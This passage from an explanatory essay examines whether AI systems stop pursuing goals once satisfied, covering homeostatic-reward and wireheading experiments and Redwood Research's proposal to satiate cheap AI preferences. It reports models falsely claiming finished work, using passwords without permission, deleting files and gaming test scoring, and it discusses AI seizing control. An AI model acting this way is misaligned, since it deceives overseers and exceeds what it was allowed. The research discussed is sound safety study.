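Finished tasks also provide the easily detected signal that premise 3 requires. A system that can run the tests can see whether they pass. That is probably a more reliable sign of a finished task than fullness is of having eaten enough.

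This argument holds only if the system runs into limits or penalties during training, learns the general habit, and keeps it on tasks that are much longer or involve far more resources. It is weaker for open-ended scores, which extra computing might always raise a little.

### Why it might not

Training may leave out the drawbacks that make it better to stop at some point. Extra work by an agent can use up electricity, slow down other people's programs, or annoy its users, but none of this affects a pass/fail score unless the developer includes it. Breeders selected meat chickens for early growth, and the parent birds, which live longer, now need their food rationed. Similarly, a system trained on hour-long tasks and then put to work for weeks could have learned to stop at a point that suited only the short tasks. But even meat chickens do stop eating, so this is more a reason to expect satiation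 at the wrong level than to expect none.

A system's goals also need not match its reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly. No model can represent every possible solution, the training examples are a limited sample of the real world, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best answer. But falling slightly short of the best answer is very different from having a different goal, so this general argument gives only modest support to the claim that a system's goals differ from its reward.

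In one of their examples, a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may fail when the background is unusual, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects. Similarly, if having more computing power usually went along with success in training, a system might learn to seek it even where a small amount would do. A system with an open-ended reward might also acquire a modest goal. Natural selection rewarded offspring without limit, yet people have fewer children as they get richer. This gap between reward and goals makes it harder to predict satiation from a bounded reward or endless striving from an unbounded one.

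In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against relying on satiation. They compare a person's desire for oxygen, which ends once there is enough, with the desire to improve the world, which may never end. Someone with both desires still has a reason to want more. Similarly, they argue, a system trained on many things might have many goals, and one open-ended goal would be enough to keep it seeking more.

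For example, suppose a system has ten wants that each need only one unit of resources, and one weak want that adds 0.001 in value for every unit spent on it. If the system can get 1,000 units without effort, it will use 10 on the satiable wants and 990 on the weak one. The weakness of that want makes no difference, because nothing else competes for the surplus. But if the effort of getting each unit subtracts 0.01 in value, the system will stop at ten, because the weak want isn't worth pursuing.

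Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems far more capable than people, for which taking more resources would presumably be easy. They add that a satiable goal can have the same effect as an insatiable one if the system is never certain it has achieved the goal, as Bostrom argues, or if it wants to protect the result forever. A system that wanted only to paint one car red might build defences around the car. They also note that a satiable system could still be dangerous if it took a whole solar system to satisfy it.

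The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much time and other resources it takes to pursue a goal further. A person who never tires of improving the world still has to sleep, earn a living and deal with other people's objections, all of which take time away from improving it. As AI systems become more capable, each further unit of what they pursue probably takes fewer resources, so the point at which they stop is later. In the checking example, a ten-thousandfold fall in price raised the stopping point only from six checks to 19, but where returns flattened more slowly, the same fall multiplied the best amount of computing by a hundred.

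Developers could try penalising excess effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only a superficial change that would not last as the system became much more capable. They think that pushing towards a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing by just the right amount, and that a lazy system might build a hard-working one to do its job. They support this mainly with their reading of past research on the problem, so it remains a prediction. They also doubt that companies would try, because persistent agents are more profitable. That seems right for difficult problems, but companies also pay for the computing their systems use, so they have a commercial reason to discourage waste on easy ones.

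If some of a system's wants are satiable, developers could also satisfy them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares such wants to hunger. Most people would steal food if they were starving, so stable societies try to make sure that nobody has to. The essay's main candidate for this approach is a system that wants a high score for each attempt. Developers could give it the full score unless they caught it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work to keep it trying.

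By the essay's reasoning, a system with only such wants should not try to seize control unless it is more confident of succeeding than of continuing to receive the score. If it gets 99% of the best it could hope for and thinks developers are 90% likely to keep their promise, it would need more than about an 89% chance of success. But the same policy could backfire if one of the system's wants is open-ended. If a system's motives were nine parts desire for high scores and one part desire for power, then once the first was satisfied, the second would largely determine what it does next.

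## Experiments on artificial agents with rewards that run out

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AI systems' wants when doing so takes few resources works best if those wants fade with satisfaction. Researchers have built something like this into small artificial agents through a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for bringing an internal variable, such as its store of food, closer to a target level. Experiments on these agents can test whether a reward with diminishing returns and a ceiling leads them to stop pursuing something once they have enough.

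### A reward for relieving a need

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed the standard version, which Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) describe in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. This version defines the agent's drive as a measure of how far its internal state is from the target. The reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it.

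Suppose an agent has a single need, h, with a target of zero, and its drive is D = h². The table shows the reward it gets as it reduces the need in equal steps.

| Need before | Need after | Fall in drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 to 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 to 0 | 0.01 |

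The rewards shrink because the drive is defined as the square of h. If the drive were just h, every step would give a reward of 0.1.

The five rewards add up to 0.25, which is the drive the agent started with. Over three steps, for example, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

because the drives in the middle cancel. The same happens over any number of steps. Since a drive can't be negative, the total can never exceed the starting drive D₀. Letting the need grow back doesn't get around this ceiling. If h rises from 0 to 0.5 again, the agent loses 0.25, and relieving the need a second time only wins that back.

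If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and end of the attempt. An agent could then stay hungry until the last moment, eat, and earn as much as one that ate straight away. With a discount of 1% per step, relieving a drive of 0.25 after 100 steps is worth only 0.09. Keramati and Gutkin showed in general that maximising the discounted total of these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted total of the drive, so the agent does best by keeping its needs low throughout.

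### Removing a shortage or holding a target

An agent whose need has reached zero gains nothing by eating more, but it loses nothing either. To give it a reason to stop, the drive has to rise on both sides of the target. Suppose the target is 1 unit of food in the body and the drive is (x − 1)², where x is the amount the agent has. The agent earns 0.01 by going from 0.9 to 1.0, but loses 0.01 by going on to 1.1 and another 0.03 by going on to 1.2.

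To keep an agent working toward a target, something must also keep moving it away from that target. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in Keramati and Gutkin's model the agent's internal state stays fixed unless the agent acts, so it can reach the target once and then do nothing forever. In their own version the state keeps changing, and tiredness forces the agent to rest. Their simulated agents learned to look after themselves without knowing in advance how their bodies worked. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), another simulated agent wandered at first, but once it had learned where its resources were, it walked straight to them whenever it ran low.

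*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent's total reward. An agent aiming for exactly 5 points should keep scoring at 3 and stop scoring at 5, so it has to know how many points it already has. The researchers therefore add a running total to what the agent observes. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could reach various scores the researchers chose, and they used the running total to tell it which score to aim for. This supports premise 3, since an agent that can register how much it has can learn to stop at a particular amount.

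### Rewards for novelty

Rewards for exploring also shrink with repetition, much as animals habituate or get bored. One common version gives a reward of 1/√N the Nth time the agent sees a view in the current attempt, so the reward is 1 the first time, 0.71 the second, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compared this version with a homeostatic reward.

These rewards shrink with repetition, but their total has no ceiling. Seeing the same view a hundred times yields 18.6 in total and seeing it ten thousand times yields about 199, so only the time limit restricts how much an agent can collect. The reward also doesn't recover during an attempt, whereas a need returns after it has been met.

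Metoyer gave some agents a need for new views that grew back over time, and gave others the novelty reward. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. With the novelty reward, 17 of 20 training runs learned to do this. With the need, 11 of 20 did when it grew back slowly, and none did when it grew back four times as fast. Perhaps the need was satisfied too soon, since five new views relieved it almost completely. But then a need that returned faster should have helped, so this can't be the full explanation.

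### Agents that could reset their own needs

A bounded reward seems fairly safe from cheating, since an agent can gain only so much that way. Metoyer's main experiments tested this by giving agents a way to relieve their needs without doing anything useful. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent raises its own reward signal directly.

The main task used the same grid, with a limit of 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t gave a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, so a quick solution received almost 1. The agents also had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or moving the door reduced its need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75, which was also the most reward the needs could give in one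 attempt.

When agents had no way to cheat, these needs helped them learn the task. Agents learned it in all 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, compared with 11 of 20 runs when they received only the reward for reaching the goal.

In other runs, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it set all three needs to zero. An agent that used it on the first step immediately received a reward of 0.75, the most an agent could get without reaching the goal. Solving the task still gave much more. In a typical layout, an agent could reset its needs, reach the goal about 17 steps later and collect about 1.7 in total. Needs that grow quickly can greatly reduce an agent's reward on the way to the goal, so Metoyer calculated the rewards of solutions in 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used in the reset experiments, the best solution Metoyer found for each layout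 used the reset once or twice and earned at least 1.46, even with discounting.

The agents almost never learned to do this. The table shows in how many of 20 runs they learned each task. "Rescaling" means that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, divided advantages by their spread within each batch, much as GRPO does.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
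|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | yes | 1 | 20 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | no | 0 | 20 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | yes | 1 | 11 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | no | 0 | 20 |
| Key, door and ball | 1/160 | yes | 0 | 20 |

In the first task, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action and 71 of 80 succeeded without it. In the second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset action and 20 of 20 succeeded without it.

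In the first task, the trained agents pressed the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their choices in general were close to random. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of them, and they usually ran out of time. Even so, they collected 93 to 96% of the reward available from the needs. Metoyer summarizes the result as the algorithm failing to learn the task, which is a safer claim than that it learned to tamper.

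Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full attempt, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75. Behaving better can then add little to the reward it gets from its needs, and the constant small rewards may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically within the first 30,000 of two million training steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and then failed, only seven had partly learned to reach it before getting worse.

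On this account, the needs were no longer useful as guides. An agent that could relieve its need to open doors without opening any had no reason to go near the door until it had learned about the goal. Similarly, a mouse that could switch off its own hunger neurons might never learn where the food was.

### A price on resetting

Metoyer also subtracted a penalty from the reward each time an agent used the reset. These runs used the first task, with rescaling and needs that grew by 1/160 per step.

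| Penalty per reset | Runs that solved the task, of 20 | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, every run succeeded, though agents learned more slowly than those with no reset action. An agent that pressed the reset 91 times would now lose about 9, far more than the 0.75 it could gain, so acting at random was no longer worthwhile. Metoyer had predicted that this penalty would be too small and that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed. As in the earlier examples of checking a bug fix, capping the reward didn't produce good behaviour by itself, but adding a modest penalty did.

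The ceiling did make some difference. Some agents exploited their needs by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed reward for each pick-up or door movement, all 20 runs without rescaling ended up doing this, with about 297 pick-ups per attempt. None did under the same conditions with the homeostatic reward. With rescaling, some homeostatic runs did, and more of them when needs grew faster. At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 runs ended this way, which explains why only 11 solved the task without the reset. These agents were losing reward overall, because they kept one need low while the other two rose close to their maximum.

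Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before running the tests, and 9 of them failed, including the one about the penalty. Metoyer expected dropping and grabbing to appear in the second task too, but it died out in all but one of those runs. Metoyer also expected needs that grow back to make agents learn faster, by adding urgency. Agents whose needs grew back at 1/160 per step took a median of 312,000 steps to solve the task, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. The needs seem to have helped mainly by rewarding agents once each for the key and the door.

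This single-author preprint covers one algorithm and two small puzzles in which the reset was always available. The algorithm includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and Metoyer didn't test other bonus sizes, which could matter a lot because the failing agents were acting almost at random. Metoyer also calculated the value of solving the task only after the experiments, and nobody outside the project recorded when the predictions were made. Still, the gaps in the results are too large to be chance, and they show that capping what an agent can earn by cheating doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find something better to do.

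Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen when training language models if a score the model can give itself were combined with a rare reward for the task. The experiments don't test this.

### Can language models hold a target?

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a set of tests for agents that have to stop at the right amount, set in a grid world where an agent looks for food, drink, gold and silver. In one test, the agent gets points for eating but loses points when the food in its body falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one, so an agent that eats as much as possible does badly. In another, food grows back more slowly when there is less of it and not at all once it is gone, so an agent that eats too fast starves later.

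Pihlakas distinguishes bodily needs, which have a natural limit, from open-ended goals such as collecting gold. The tests can include diminishing returns for open-ended goals. If an agent's score is the square root of its gold plus the square root of its silver, ten pieces of each score 6.3, while twenty of gold and none of silver score 4.5. If each piece were always worth one point, both collections would score 20 and the agent would have no reason to balance them. Pihlakas also wants to ensure that open-ended goals never outweigh safety, however much gold is available.

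In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simplified versions of similar tests. The models had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one or several quantities near their targets, or balance open-ended goals with diminishing returns. They often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the goals. Many then drifted into ignoring the targets or pursuing one goal without limit while neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the mistakes systematically resembled those of a system trying to maximise something, so the models weren't merely confused.

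Such a drift could also come from imitation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models sometimes copied their own earlier behaviour, and a model that has increased its consumption a few times may simply continue the pattern in its text so far. Clearing the history and restarting the model from the same state could test this. A model that was copying itself should behave well again, while one that had come to favour having more should keep increasing its consumption. The preprint first appeared in September 2025, and newer models may hold targets for longer. But the tests were very simple, with the goals stated openly, so the models' failure after a good start is a warning about long tasks.

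### Stopping too early, or too late

Language models seem to stop working too early on some tasks and too late on others. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes a researcher's experience mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Given a large, loosely specified job, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where the omission was difficult to notice. When the researcher then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't.

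Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of space to work in, and Opus 4.6 did better but still tended to stop early on very long tasks. Stopping early in this way isn't satiation in the sense of having enough of what the task was for. The essay suggests that training on work that is hard to check rewarded models for appearing to succeed. A grader that can't detect a missing section gives the same score with or without it, so the score reaches its maximum before the work is complete. Artificial sweeteners similarly fool a detector of sugar. The essay also mentions that training may have included a penalty for length, or a risk of failing by running out of room, either of which would give a system a reason to finish early.

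The essay's impressions come from unusually difficult tasks, many of them long and unsupervised, so they don't show how often models stop early in ordinary use. It gives about a 70% chance that the problems it describes will be much smaller within a year. Its most confident prediction is that models will less often stop early for no good reason. It predicts that similar problems will persist where even experts find the work hard to judge.

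On difficult tasks the same models sometimes went too far, such as by using passwords without permission or deleting files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents had gone far beyond the limits of a test, apparently to learn how it was scored. Pursuing a score can lead a system to do too little or too much, because it may do less than the task needs when that is enough to get the score, and more than the task allows when it isn't.

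### Measuring what is enough for an AI system

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AI systems' wants when this is easy to do might help if part of the trouble is that the systems want high scores. The essay compares such a system to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer when the trainer controls the food. If the dog is out of the trainer's sight and food has spilled nearby, it may be less helpful than a dog that has eaten. Developers increasingly want AI systems to do safety research that people can't easily check, which puts the systems in a similar position to the unwatched dog.

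The essay suggests finding out how much is enough by offering a system choices on real tasks. The system would choose between a guaranteed reward for cooperating, such as a particular score, and a gamble. The gamble might give a 99% chance of whatever the system wants most among the things developers can easily give, and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. Developers would adjust the guaranteed reward until the system was roughly indifferent between the two, and repeat this for different kinds of task. Stauffer and colleagues used a similar method to measure how much monkeys valued juice.

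The amount developers must guarantee depends on how quickly the want fades. Suppose they can cheaply give at most 100 units of something and need to provide 99% of its maximum value. If the system values every unit equally, they have to guarantee 99 units. If the value of x units is 1 − e^(−x), which levels off quickly, 4.6 units are enough. The proposal can therefore work even for a want that doesn't fade, if the maximum is cheap. But choices between cheap things can't reveal a desire for something expensive, such as power, and the essay acknowledges that its procedure doesn't protect against such desires.

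The essay's trial of the idea shows that it is far from working. The author explained the proposal to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it either $50 for charity, plus $5 for doing the task well, or a 90% chance of some cheap thing of its choice. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose the donation, but the author had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the other option, so the choice was weak evidence of what the model wanted. In the second attempt, it declined to choose and denied having such preferences. The essay notes that the model may have thought that admitting to a desire for reward would be unwelcome. A model might also doubt that developers would pay.

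The procedure doesn't suit some wants. If a system wanted developers to keep a permanent copy of it, they couldn't honestly offer this repeatedly on different tasks, because they would eventually either keep the copy or not. If the rewards did reduce misbehaviour, that could create other problems, because researchers would have fewer natural examples of it to study and developers might wrongly conclude that a strange action was only a harmless quirk. The essay also says that the approach would stop working for systems far more powerful than people, which could be confident of taking whatever they wanted.

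People who commented on drafts disagreed most about whether satisfied systems would do worse work. Some saw little reason to expect worse work, while others thought it would almost certainly make the proposal fail. A desire for reward might keep a system trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. But a system that already had its reward could have less reason to fake success, and any genuine wish to be helpful might have more influence. Metoyer's agents had their needs met and didn't do the task, but they are only weak evidence for the worry because they had never learned the task. Developers could test a trained system directly by comparing its work with and without the guaranteed reward.

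If the system's work did get worse, a little more training might fix it, since it would already have the necessary skills. But the essay points out that training a system to try hard even after being rewarded could also teach it to care less about the reward. The amount that used to satisfy it would then no longer be enough, just as people get used to a pay rise.
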